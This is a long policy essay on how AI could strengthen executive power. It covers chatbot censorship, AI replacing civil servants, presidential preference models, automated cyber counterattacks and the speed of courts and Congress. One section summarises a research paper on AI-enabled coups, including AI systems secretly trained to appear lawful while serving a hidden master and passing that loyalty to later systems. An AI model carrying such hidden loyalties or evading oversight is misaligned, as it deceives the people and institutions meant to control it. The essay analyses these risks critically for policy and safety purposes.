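|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Ban on output, with approval before release | Advisory asking for permission | Condition of purchase |
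| Who decides | The internet regulator | The IT ministry | Each agency that buys a model |
| Penalty | A fine or closure | Unclear, with a threat of action under existing law | Loss of the contract |
| Appeal | Courts under party control | Courts, but the ministry withdrew the demand first | Contract appeal boards and federal courts |
| What models did | Refused or slanted many answers on Chinese politics | Gemini stopped answering some election questions, as it did elsewhere | Effect unknown |

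Only China has kept a ban on political output, and the effects are by far the clearest in its models. India's case shows that a democratic government can quickly seek the same power after one embarrassing AI answer, and that industry can resist when it is free to complain.

### Bans, purchase conditions and informal pressure

US free-speech law treats these three instruments very differently.

A ban on output prohibits a developer's model from saying certain things to anyone. US courts are most suspicious of bans that depend on viewpoint and of systems that require approval before publication. They would almost certainly strike down a US copy of China's Article 4. It is less certain how far the First Amendment protects a model's output in general. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected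 speech. Developers can argue that they express themselves through how they train a model, and users can claim a right to receive information.

The government has wide freedom to set conditions on what it buys, just as it can choose the textbooks for a military academy, but it may not use a contract to control what a contractor says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. An agency can therefore insist on a neutral model for its own staff, but would have a weak legal case for demanding changes to the version that the public uses. In practice, a condition on the agency's model may still affect the public version, because training a second model is expensive and a developer may change the answers for everyone to keep one large customer.

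Informal pressure is a request backed by a threat, such as a phone call from an official who also controls a licence. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade a company to suppress speech but may not coerce it. ABC relied on this principle when it challenged the early review of its broadcasting licences. But in another case that year, the Court turned away people who said that officials had pushed social media companies to remove posts, because they could not show that the pressure had caused the removals. A chatbot user would find it even harder to show that a bland answer resulted from an official's call to the developer months earlier.

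Informal pressure is the easiest method for officials to use in secret and the hardest to challenge in court. The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies publish their responses to government requests about output and tell users when formal requests or informal pressure have influenced an answer.

### Fraud, abuse material and weapons

Supporters of regulation reply that a government can ban AI-generated child abuse material, fraud and help with weapons without controlling anyone's opinions. Democracies already ban these things in other media, and most of those bans have not led to political censorship.

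The reply is strongest for abuse material, because officials can identify a violation from the image itself. It also holds for instructions for making a nerve agent, which are dangerous whatever the user's politics. Amodei's proposal to block models only over four listed risks follows the same approach, though officials could interpret one of them, loss of control over AI, too broadly.

Fraud is a harder case, because officials have to decide what is true or what a user could expect. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices, proposed a policy on accuracy in AI. Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers a model towards ideological aims instead of what users request or reasonably expect (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). Honest technical errors, blocking illegal content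 and preventing cyberattacks would not count as deception, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

Part of this is ordinary consumer protection. If a company advertised a neutral assistant and secretly trained it to favour one party, its customers would have a fair complaint. But the FTC also said that Colorado's AI law, which is meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, appeared to force companies to alter their models' output to advance the state's "ideological objectives". To apply the policy, the commission would have to decide when a correction for discrimination makes an answer less accurate, and people disagree about that largely along political lines.

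The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the commission that the proposal violates the First Amendment because it would have officials decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also warned that the proposal's vague wording would help officials improperly pressure developers. The objection is weaker against a rule limited to false statements that a company makes about its own product.

China's rules combine political censorship with restrictions on harmful content. Article 4 prohibits terrorism and pornography in the same passage as damage to the nation's image. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, which praised companies for getting better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* described another campaign, against impersonation, false information and content harmful to children.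 Most democracies would recognise those aims, but the same regulator runs both kinds of control, and developers can use the same filters for both. A legislature that wants to keep them separate therefore has to put a closed list of prohibited output in the statute.

A court or an auditor could use Liu and colleagues' method to check whether such a list is working. They could send a model the same request several times, changing only the country, party or leader, and compare the answers. A rule against help with nerve agents should produce the same refusal every time, but if a rule protects the government, the answers should differ depending on who is named. The check would miss a rule that blocks political organising for everyone equally, even though such a rule would mostly help whoever is already in office.

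## An executive branch that works through AI systems

The argument's fourth premise is that AI systems could replace the soldiers, police officers and clerks whose cooperation rulers now need. This would remove one of the oldest restraints on officeholders' power. It could happen with or without an AI regulator, because a government can use AI for its own work regardless of the rules it sets for companies.

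### Why rulers need other people

A ruler needs thousands of people to search houses and audit tax returns, and any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. There are also never enough of them to watch everyone. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving his own opinions, recalls that one per cent of East Germany's population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff.

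Patel's example of the East German border guards slightly simplifies the history. On the evening of 9 November 1989, a party spokesman mistakenly announced that citizens could leave the country immediately, and crowds gathered at the Berlin crossings. Nobody seems to have ordered the guards to shoot. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at Bornholmer Strasse, telephoned his superiors repeatedly, got no useful answer, and opened the gate on his own authority. An automated border might have stayed closed even without a cruel order, if it had standing instructions to keep the gate closed.

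A clearer refusal took place inside a democracy. In September 1972 John Dean, Nixon's lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax authority, a list of hundreds of staff and donors of Nixon's election opponent, George McGovern, and asked him to investigate them. Walters warned Dean that this would be disastrous and took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe and later gave it to a congressional committee. Nixon could dismiss Walters, and planned to, but he would then have needed a successor willing to investigate the people on the list and staff willing to help.

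This restraint often fails. American soldiers carried out the massacre at My Lai in 1968, and the Stasi had no trouble finding informers. People also refuse lawful orders they dislike. But a ruler who depends on thousands of people can't be sure that all of them will go along with something illegal, and that uncertainty is a reason not to try.

### Obedience, leaks and hidden attribution

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why AI systems might not provide the same restraint. Civil servants have some legal protection against dismissal if they refuse to break the law, and may be prosecuted under the next president if they break it. They also have consciences, friends and political opinions. An AI system has none of these reasons to refuse an illegal order unless somebody builds one in, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect governments to choose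 systems that obey.

Leaks could become rarer too. Employees revealed the Pentagon Papers, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The government would design its AI systems to protect secrets, so officials might give them the most controversial work. Abuses could also become harder to trace. People can usually identify a police officer by face or badge, but if an AI system hacked a rival politician's email, the politician might never learn that the government was responsible.

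The evidence so far is mixed for these predictions about how governments will build and buy AI. Commercial models refuse some government requests, as Anthropic's did. AI systems can also leave a more complete record of an order than a phone call between two officials would, if the law requires agencies to preserve it.

Barak adds that AI agents willing to refuse an abusive order might still fail to recognise one. Suppose the tax authority replaced its staff with AI agents, and its leaders ordered audits of their political enemies. Each agent might receive one name and a plausible reason. Even an honest and careful agent could have no way of knowing who had chosen the name. Walters understood his list because he knew who had sent it and could see that the names had McGovern in common. An AI agent would need similar information about the whole programme of audits to recognise the abuse.

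### Enforcing every rule

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described five ways AI could strengthen the US presidency. Two concern emergencies and secret, high-speed operations. The other three concern the staff a president needs to enforce the law, persuade the public and control the government.

Rozenshtein calls the first of these "perfect enforcement". The United States has thousands of criminal laws and millions of regulations, far more than officials can enforce, so prosecutors and police choose which violations to pursue. The Supreme Court usually refuses to review a decision not to enforce a rule, partly because agencies must allocate scarce resources. If AI detects every violation at little cost, limited resources no longer force officials to be lenient.

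In his immigration example, a president orders the Department of Homeland Security to build one system that combines face recognition, financial records and social media, finds everyone who has overstayed a visa, and automatically generates an order against each person. The president could claim to be fulfilling the constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The system might even treat people more consistently than human officers do. But Congress often sets harsh penalties on the assumption that officials will ignore minor cases, so full enforcement could punish people far more severely than legislators intended.

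After a violation is detected, officers still have to detain people and judges still have to hear cases, although a government can send out fines and tax demands with little involvement from either. Enforcing every rule against everyone would also anger the president's own supporters, who might persuade Congress to repeal the worst rules.

A president trying to consolidate power would therefore benefit more from perfect detection than from perfect enforcement. AI systems could detect everyone's violations, and officials could prosecute only their opponents. Each defendant would have broken the law and would have to prove that the government had chosen them for a forbidden reason.

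### Messages without limit

The second mechanism is government messaging at almost unlimited scale. US courts hold that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and Rozenshtein points out that the doctrine does not limit volume. Messages used to require writers, printers and broadcasters, but AI can write a different message for each citizen at almost no cost.

Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027. A parent in Ohio who worries about safety reads in AI-generated posts, which include invented local crime statistics, that a congressional investigation threatens police funding. A neighbour who cares about civil liberties reads that the same investigation is a partisan witch-hunt. Meanwhile, the White House persuades social media companies to show less news about the hearings. Rozenshtein cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions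 of posts a day and writes personalised replies.

The law restricts this more than his account suggests. Officials may not coerce platforms into burying news, and annual spending laws forbid agencies to pay for publicity or propaganda that Congress has not authorised. Federal auditors have applied that ban when agencies hid that they were the source of a message. It is also uncertain how well a large volume of messages persuades people, since opponents can mass-produce them too. A government would gain more if its opponents had to use weaker models.

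### The power to dismiss

The third mechanism depends on the unitary executive theory, a constitutional doctrine under which all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, traces the theory to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including John Roberts and Samuel Alito, now Supreme Court justices. Its supporters rely on the opening words of Article II of the Constitution, which give "the executive Power" to one president.

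For ninety years the Court allowed an exception for agencies run by a group of commissioners, such as the Federal Trade Commission. Congress could bar the president from dismissing the commissioners without a cause such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of misconduct.

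In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the commission makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, which are all executive work. He reasoned that voters can hold a president responsible for that work only if the president can dismiss the people who do it. The Court overruled what remained of the 1935 decision that had protected commissioners.

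On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's dismissal of a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Bomboy (2026) calls that ruling narrow and explains that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court kept the governors' removal protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

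Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, asked what the reasoning would mean for ordinary civil servants, who also exercise some executive power. The Congressional Research Service treats that as an open question. But if Congress set up an independent commission to write binding rules for AI developers, the president could very probably dismiss its members at will.

### A model of the president's wishes

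Dismissing the head of an agency does not give a president control over everyone who works there. Before Dwight Eisenhower took office, President Harry Truman predicted that the former general would give orders and nothing would happen. "Poor Ike", he said, "it won't be a bit like the Army." The executive branch has nearly three million civilian employees, who make most of its decisions without the president's knowledge.

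Rozenshtein thinks AI could solve that problem for presidents. The White House would train a model, which he calls "TrumpGPT", on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Staff throughout the government would have to submit memos and decisions to the model and change whatever it marked as contrary to the president's wishes. Aides would periodically show the president a sample of its judgements and correct it. The model could produce a presidential opinion on wetlands permits or organic labels, even if the president had never thought about either.

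In his lecture, Rozenshtein cited a precedent from early 2025. He said the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting group set up by Trump, used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to an email inviting them to resign. He said the group also used AI to judge whether employees' work was essential, based on their replies to a later email asking what they had done that week. He argued that the same method could assess loyalty or dissent in every work email, and that Meta could not stop it because anyone can run Llama. He was less certain two months later, in a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith. He described an attempt, known from press reports, to run the weekly lists through Llama 2, but said he didn't know how far it had got.

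Goldsmith raised several doubts in that conversation, which he published as a transcript, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A president's preferences can be unstable. Trump had said he would not have wanted the second strike that his subordinates ordered on a suspected drug-smuggling boat, and Goldsmith doubted that a model would have predicted this. Officials also discover facts by arguing with each other. A president might also want the model to learn from an expert minister rather than from the president. Above all, Goldsmith questioned whether the US government was competent to build such a system within three to five years.

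Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to represent the president better than the current staff do. He conceded that it would help least with famous decisions, where close aides already know what the president wants, but it would help most with routine ones, such as asylum applications. A model could score every application, and the White House could raise or lower the required score nationwide. A president who wanted to refuse or accept almost everyone would no longer have to persuade thousands of officers.

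That example is much more plausible than a model that approves every memo, because the task is narrow and one agency could do it alone. It also shows that a president can gain a great deal of control through a single adjustable number, without an accurate copy of their mind.

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argued in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that presidents would gain more from information flowing up to them than from sending their preferences down. DiNapoli imagined one model in the Oval Office, with separate agents reading each department's data and advising the president directly. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency rules, which do not bind the president in the same way they bind agencies. The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches would still apply, as would the law on keeping presidential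 records. A model that sends information up would work well with one that sends preferences down, since a president who sees what every agency is doing can correct the ones that disobey.

### From control to a coup

A president could use an obedient administration without breaking any law. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought, considers what happens if leaders go further. It concerns humans using AI to stage a coup, as Filan (2025) describes it in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, which is a separate danger from AI systems seizing power for themselves.

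A traditional coup needs soldiers, and a leader who wants to stay in office illegally needs officials who will ignore the courts. The Forethought paper identifies three ways in which AI could make those people unnecessary:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody trains a system to appear lawful while serving a hidden master, and the system might pass the same loyalty on to later systems that it helps to build.
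- **Exclusive access.** A small group has AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Only the first requires a large automated executive. Armed forces would also have to trust AI with many weapons before a leader could do without soldiers, so legislators would have some time to object. A coup through exclusive access could come earlier, and either a president or a company's chief executive could attempt it.

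A legislature that guards against one of the three dangers could worsen another. Inspectors would need access to a developer's training process to look for secret loyalties, and a regulator is an obvious body to send them. But the same regulator could create exclusive access if it kept the best models from the public and let the government keep using them.

### The cost of watching every camera

Rulers lack the labour to watch 100 million US cameras, but Patel estimates that having AI models do it would cost about $31.5 billion a year. The estimate assumes that models process one frame from each camera every ten seconds, or about 315 trillion frames a year. Each frame uses about 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, at a price of 10 cents per million tokens.

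On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. The research group Epoch AI estimated a slightly faster fall, about 13-fold, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). The annual bill would then fall as follows:

| Years after Patel's estimate | Tenfold fall each year | 13-fold fall each year |
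|---|---|---|
| 0 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 1 | $3.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2 | $315 million | $187 million |
| 3 | $32 million | $14 million |

Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a given score on benchmark tests, and the cost of reading camera images may not fall as fast. The number of cameras is also uncertain. *I want the deal that the US government got*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it at about 70 million for 2018, which would reduce the first year's cost to $22 billion. Neither uncertainty matters much if prices keep falling at close to these rates.

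The costs that Patel leaves out matter more:

- obtaining the footage, since shops and homeowners own many of the cameras and store the images themselves;
- sending and storing the images;
- the model's written output, because his price covers only what the model reads;
- identifying people and following them from one camera to the next;
- reading more frames, since a person can walk past a camera in less than ten seconds;
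- checking the model's alarms and acting on them.

The last item could be the largest. If the model raised a false alarm on only one frame in a million, it would raise about 315 million a year, or more than 860,000 a day. A government would have to employ a huge staff to check them, let another AI system do it, or act on many mistakes, which might not bother a state that mainly wanted to frighten people.

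Reading documents costs far less than watching cameras. According to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity*, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau receives about 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none. If each report were 2,000 tokens long, a model could read them all for about $800 at Patel's price. The government already has these reports, so it wouldn't need to install or connect anything.

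Patel also says that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a bank, telephone company or email provider. That was the traditional rule, but in 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for extended records of a mobile phone's location. Agencies can still buy a lot of personal data from commercial brokers. Where the law does not protect privacy, the shortage of people to read the data has done so, but that protection is disappearing quickly.

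### What the US government does now

US agencies have to publish most of their uses of AI. The list for 2025 contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, put the growth since President Biden's last year at 70 per cent, which implies a starting figure of about 2,100. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that agencies had probably both found new uses and reported more of them. She also pointed to NASA, whose list had grown especially fast.

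Most of the work is routine. Common tasks include summarising documents, analysing data and running chatbots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Only about half of the uses, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full operation. Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) reports that agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning they can affect decisions with legal or other serious consequences for someone.

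A high-impact use of AI is not necessarily coercive. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits, reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. A faulty medical tool can kill a patient, but it does little to help a president defeat an opponent. The Justice Department reported 114 high-impact uses and Homeland Security 55. Even if all 169 of these helped officials investigate, detain or punish people, they would make up less than 5 per cent of the whole list, which also includes uses not classed as high-impact.

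That share understates the government's coercive use of AI. One face-recognition system counts as a single use even if it affects millions of people. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also lets agencies report ordinary commercial software in bulk and exempts the Department of Defense and intelligence agencies, whose uses are therefore missing from the public list.

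Some coercive uses of AI are well established. Rozenshtein notes that the FBI uses algorithms to assess the threat in thousands of calls to its tip line each day, and that federal and state police use Clearview AI, a face-recognition company with more than 60 billion images. In Project Maven, a military programme, he says 20 people with AI do the work of 2,000. People still make the final decisions in much of this work, but a commander who needs 20 analysts instead of 2,000 has far fewer people who might object or talk to the press.

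Human supervision is also weakening in civilian agencies. An official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, October 2026). In August, the National Archives advised agencies that they need not keep records when employees use AI for "personal convenience" (Will, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, 2026). The same month, the government's personnel office said that using AI to help evaluate job applicants probably did not require the stricter precautions for high-impact uses (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026).

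None of these decisions suggests a plan to consolidate power, and a staff shortage explains the first well enough. But an agency that loses employees, lets AI do their work and keeps fewer records will have fewer witnesses if a future leader gives an illegal order.

### What control over AI companies would add

The US government has done all of this without an AI regulator, so David Mathers was right that refusing to create one would not stop a government from automating its own work. A regulator could still give the executive branch better models, more leverage over developers, and the power to deny everyone else the same tools.

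Better models are probably the smallest of these advantages, because a government can already buy commercial systems or run open ones. A regulator that tested new models before release could give officials a head start, perhaps of a year over the best open models. Congress could reduce that head start by forbidding the testers to share models with the police or intelligence agencies.

Government leverage over AI developers matters more if AI systems replace civil servants, because part of the power to refuse orders then passes to the companies that train those systems. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance resembles Walters locking the list in his safe, except that one company's decision can affect every copy of its model. A regulator with the power to approve models could overcome such a refusal by withholding approval, without dismissing any officials. Officials could avoid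 the confrontation by using an open model, but it would be weaker.

A power to license AI models could let a government keep good ones from journalists, opposition parties, defence lawyers and legislators, who could use them to search public records for abuses. This is the advantage a government would find hardest to get in any other way, because running its own models does not stop others from using good ones. The US government briefly had a similar advantage in June 2026, when it let selected institutions use Mythos again while Fable, the public's version, was still offline. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that restricting dangerous models prevents some misuse but can also leave citizens with much weaker tools than the government has.

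The harm from denying citizens good AI depends on whether they could use it to restrain a government. Barak thinks AI can expand oversight just as it can expand surveillance. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubts that citizens would gain much leverage, because AI multiplies whatever power people already have and the government starts with a monopoly on violence. If Patel is right, taking AI away from citizens would harm them less than it seems, which weakens his own case against a regulator. On Barak's view, the loss would be serious, at least where courts and elections still work, because evidence of an abuse can then lead to a lawsuit or an election defeat.

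### Obedience and the voters

Some people would welcome a more obedient administration. Voters elect the president but not the civil service, so an official who quietly obstructs the president's policies may also be obstructing the voters. Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why it would be bad for an elected president to control the executive branch, provided the AI obeyed the law. Roberts reasoned similarly in the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals.

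The history of official resistance partly supports this reply. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, officials across the American South used delay and obstruction to keep Black children out of white schools for years. Citizens also suffer from slow and inconsistent administration. Rozenshtein himself expects AI to bring faster service, better compliance with the law and less bias, and says the government should use it.

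But voters also elect Congress, which writes the laws that the administration carries out. A system trained to follow the president's preferences could ignore a statute that the president dislikes, unless its designers found a reliable way to make it follow the law. Rozenshtein also asks people to imagine the same power in the hands of the party they oppose, since the next president would inherit the system.

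The democratic case for obedience is strong when officials process benefits, answer letters or inspect food, because voters can see the results and judge the president by them. It is much weaker when officials decide whom to investigate, arrest or watch, because obedient officials could help the president weaken the opposition before voters can elect it.

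## Whether legislatures, courts and the public can keep pace

Legislators, judges and voters can restrain an administration that obeys its president, but only if they act in time. The argument's fifth premise is that an executive branch working through AI can act faster than they can respond, and that the result may be hard to undo.

Oversight of a government act has four steps. Somebody outside the executive branch has to learn of the act, understand it, decide whether to object, and make the decision effective, for instance by getting officials to obey a court order. In the United States the main checks take roughly this long:

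| Check | Usual time | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency court order | Hours to a few weeks | Finding someone with the right to sue, appeals |
| Records request | 20 working days by law, often months or years in practice | Secrecy exemptions, lawsuits |
| Congressional inquiry | Several months to two years | Officials who withhold documents or witnesses |
| Election | Up to two years for the House of Representatives, four for the president | Fixed dates |

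Anthropic waited 17 days for Judge Lin's first order against the government-wide ban and more than five months for her final ruling. In the 1970s, Frank Church's Senate committee took about 15 months to investigate the intelligence agencies.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought paper on coups, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. She doubts they will automatically work at AI speed, and thinks leaders with vast AI workforces might bypass them.

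### A counterattack in three minutes

In his 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein imagined how this could happen in a cyber operation. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the US east coast's power grid. Thirty milliseconds later, an AI system at US Cyber Command detects the probe and estimates a 99.7 per cent chance that it is preparation for an attack. In less than a second the system rejects milder responses, such as blocking the intruder, and chooses a counterattack under an authorisation that officials wrote in advance. Within three minutes the system has taken down the other country's air defences, disrupted its military communications and destabilised its power grid.

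An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, after it has finished, and the president learns of it at 7:30. Congressional leaders find out later that day, when CNN reports it.

Presidents already inform Congress of military operations after the fact. When US aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, most members of Congress learned of it after the planes had left. In Rozenshtein's scenario, the president had no part in the decision either, so it describes a loss of democratic control more than a consolidation of power. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, similarly warns in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that American and foreign cyber tools could escalate a clash into armed conflict without any human deciding to start one.

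But people did make the most important decision in the scenario when they authorised the system to counterattack by itself. They could have taken months to decide, and Congress could have asked to see the decision. A defence system may need to block an intruder within milliseconds, but it rarely needs to disable another country's air defences that quickly.

### Acts that courts can still stop

Speed matters legally because courts can stop an act in progress more easily than they can repair a finished one. A judge can issue an injunction ordering officials to do something or stop doing it. Once the act is over, the judge may dismiss the case as pointless, and the victim usually has to ask for money instead. Victims can win money from the federal government only if Congress has allowed that kind of claim, and the Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue individual federal officers for violating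 the Constitution. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that fast, coordinated AI action could leave injured citizens with only these claims for money, which may be completely inadequate.

Even without AI, officials have acted faster than a judge could stop them. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador. Officials let the planes land, arguing that the order did not apply to aircraft outside US airspace. The men stayed in the prison for about four months.

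The supply-chain designation of Anthropic, by contrast, continued to cause damage for months, so courts had time to consider it. The danger therefore depends more on whether a court can later reverse an act than on how fast the act begins. A judge can unfreeze a bank account or restore a cancelled benefit, though the person affected may already have missed a rent payment. But a judge can't make officials forget private messages they have read, and courts almost never order a national election to be rerun.

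### Secret systems that nobody can fully explain

Deeks calls the use of AI in classified national-security work a "double black box". The inner box is the AI system, whose users and even programmers often cannot tell why it made a recommendation. The outer box is official secrecy, which hides the system, and often the whole operation, from the public and most of Congress.

The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a 2025 book, describes how AI affects government lawyers, who matter most in national security because few cases reach a court. A lawyer may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train a system, and so may not know whether it was collected illegally. Influence moves to the engineers who decide what the system should prioritise, even if they have no legal training. It also becomes harder to assign blame. Outsiders already struggle to learn whether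 the CIA or the military carried out a particular drone strike, and an AI error could also be the fault of a developer or contractor.

Congress may not know which incidents to investigate. Faiza Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, notes that legislators may be unable to find out why an AI weapon failed or whether an AI tool produced an important intelligence report. She supports Deeks's call for more reporting to Congress but sees a practical difficulty, because existing duties to notify Congress assume separate operations with a beginning and an end, whereas an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously.

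Secrecy probably does more damage than the opacity of the models. Auditors can test an opaque system by running matched cases through it, as Liu and colleagues did with chatbots, but only if they have access to it.

### The capability-accountability trap

Outside national security, agencies usually have to give reasons for their decisions, but judges and legislators may not understand those reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) calls this the "capability-accountability trap". New technologies create problems that only sophisticated agencies can handle, but the more sophisticated an agency becomes, the harder it is for generalists such as judges, legislators and voters to tell whether it is acting lawfully and well. If they simplify the agency until they can follow its work, it can no longer handle those problems.

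Caputo traces the courts' difficulty in overseeing expert agencies to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. Judges could not work out whether a freight rate was reasonable, so they came to check instead whether the commission had held a hearing and collected evidence. Nearly a century later, as the Supreme Court considered an air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted that when he got confused, "I go with the agency".

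Procedural checks have since multiplied until they are themselves hard to understand. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in its fine soot standard. It had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

In Caputo's view, the Supreme Court has tried to restore accountability by moving power to people the public can identify, as in its June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission. Voters then know whom to blame, but this does not help them understand what the commission did.

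Caputo wants to use AI to make complicated decisions easier to check, under three new rules:

- An agency would keep a dossier on each important AI system, covering its purpose, data, tests, known faults, changes and the officials responsible. Courts could examine it.
- If an update substantially changed the system's decisions, the agency would have to announce the change and explain its likely effects.
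- Judges would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had audited the system properly and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw.

The rule on updates would help with Rozenshtein's example of a White House that quietly raises the score an asylum seeker needs. A change that moved the approval rate beyond a set limit would no longer be secret.

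Caputo also says his plan depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of the system overseen. Otherwise, the dossier will become one more layer of paperwork. If an annual audit costs $1 million and the system decides a million claims a year, oversight costs $1 per claim. If the system grows to ten million claims a year and the same audit still covers it, the cost falls to 10 cents per claim. But if the agency replaces the model every month and every version needs a full audit, the twelve audits raise the cost to $1.20 per claim. No agency seems to have tried the whole scheme, so nobody knows whether the cost per claim would rise or fall.

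The plan also needs independent auditors. Caputo suggests a mix that includes agencies' inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. That September a judge ruled that he had broken a law requiring 30 days' notice to Congress, but she did not reinstate them.

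Even a good auditor might miss selective enforcement. A system that detects tax fraud could pass every accuracy test and still be used selectively, so auditors would also have to check whose tax returns officials had fed into it.

AI makes it easier for courts to correct future decisions but harder to correct past ones. Caputo points out that correcting one human examiner hardly affects thousands of others, whereas correcting a shared AI system changes every later decision. But by the time a court finds a fault, the system may have decided millions of claims. A judge who cancelled all those decisions would harm people whom the fault never affected, and could leave the agency with more cases than it could redo.

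### Emergencies that last for decades

A measure can also remain in force long after it becomes public knowledge. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) writes that US presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, not the Constitution. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 banking emergency, according to Becky Little at History.com.

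Congress ended the four national emergencies then in effect with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that under this law, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that kind of vote unconstitutional. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to end an emergency over a president's veto, a threshold that Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls effectively insurmountable.

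President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it into a 48th year, partly because the two countries are still carrying out agreements they signed in January 1981.

Most national emergencies end. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 that presidents declared between November 1979 and mid-September 2001. By June 2026, 23 had ended and presidents were still renewing nine. Nobody seems to have renewed or ended the remaining one, a second Iran order from 1980.

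Many of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, and lasting a long time does not by itself make them abuses. Recent presidents have used emergencies more often and for more domestic purposes. From 1981 until January 2025, presidents declared about seven per four-year term, and Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term, according to The Spokesman-Review. One was an energy emergency, which Diamond reports agencies used to keep coal plants open and reduce environmental reviews. The administration's efforts to stop new wind farms, which Diamond also reports, are hard to reconcile with an energy shortage.

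Courts have ended some of these measures. In February 2026, about a year after Trump first used an emergency law to impose tariffs, the Supreme Court struck down his global tariffs because the law did not authorise them. A judge also blocked his use of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding that his reasons were "simply untethered to facts". But Diamond counts nearly 100 legal powers that require only a declaration of emergency, which leaves a judge little to check.

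Rozenshtein expects AI to produce more lasting emergencies. After an AI attack on the power grid, a president might order AI systems to monitor all network traffic. The attack could end within 48 hours, but the monitoring might continue. Congress can sometimes end an unwanted programme by refusing to pay for it, but that becomes less effective as AI surveillance gets cheaper.
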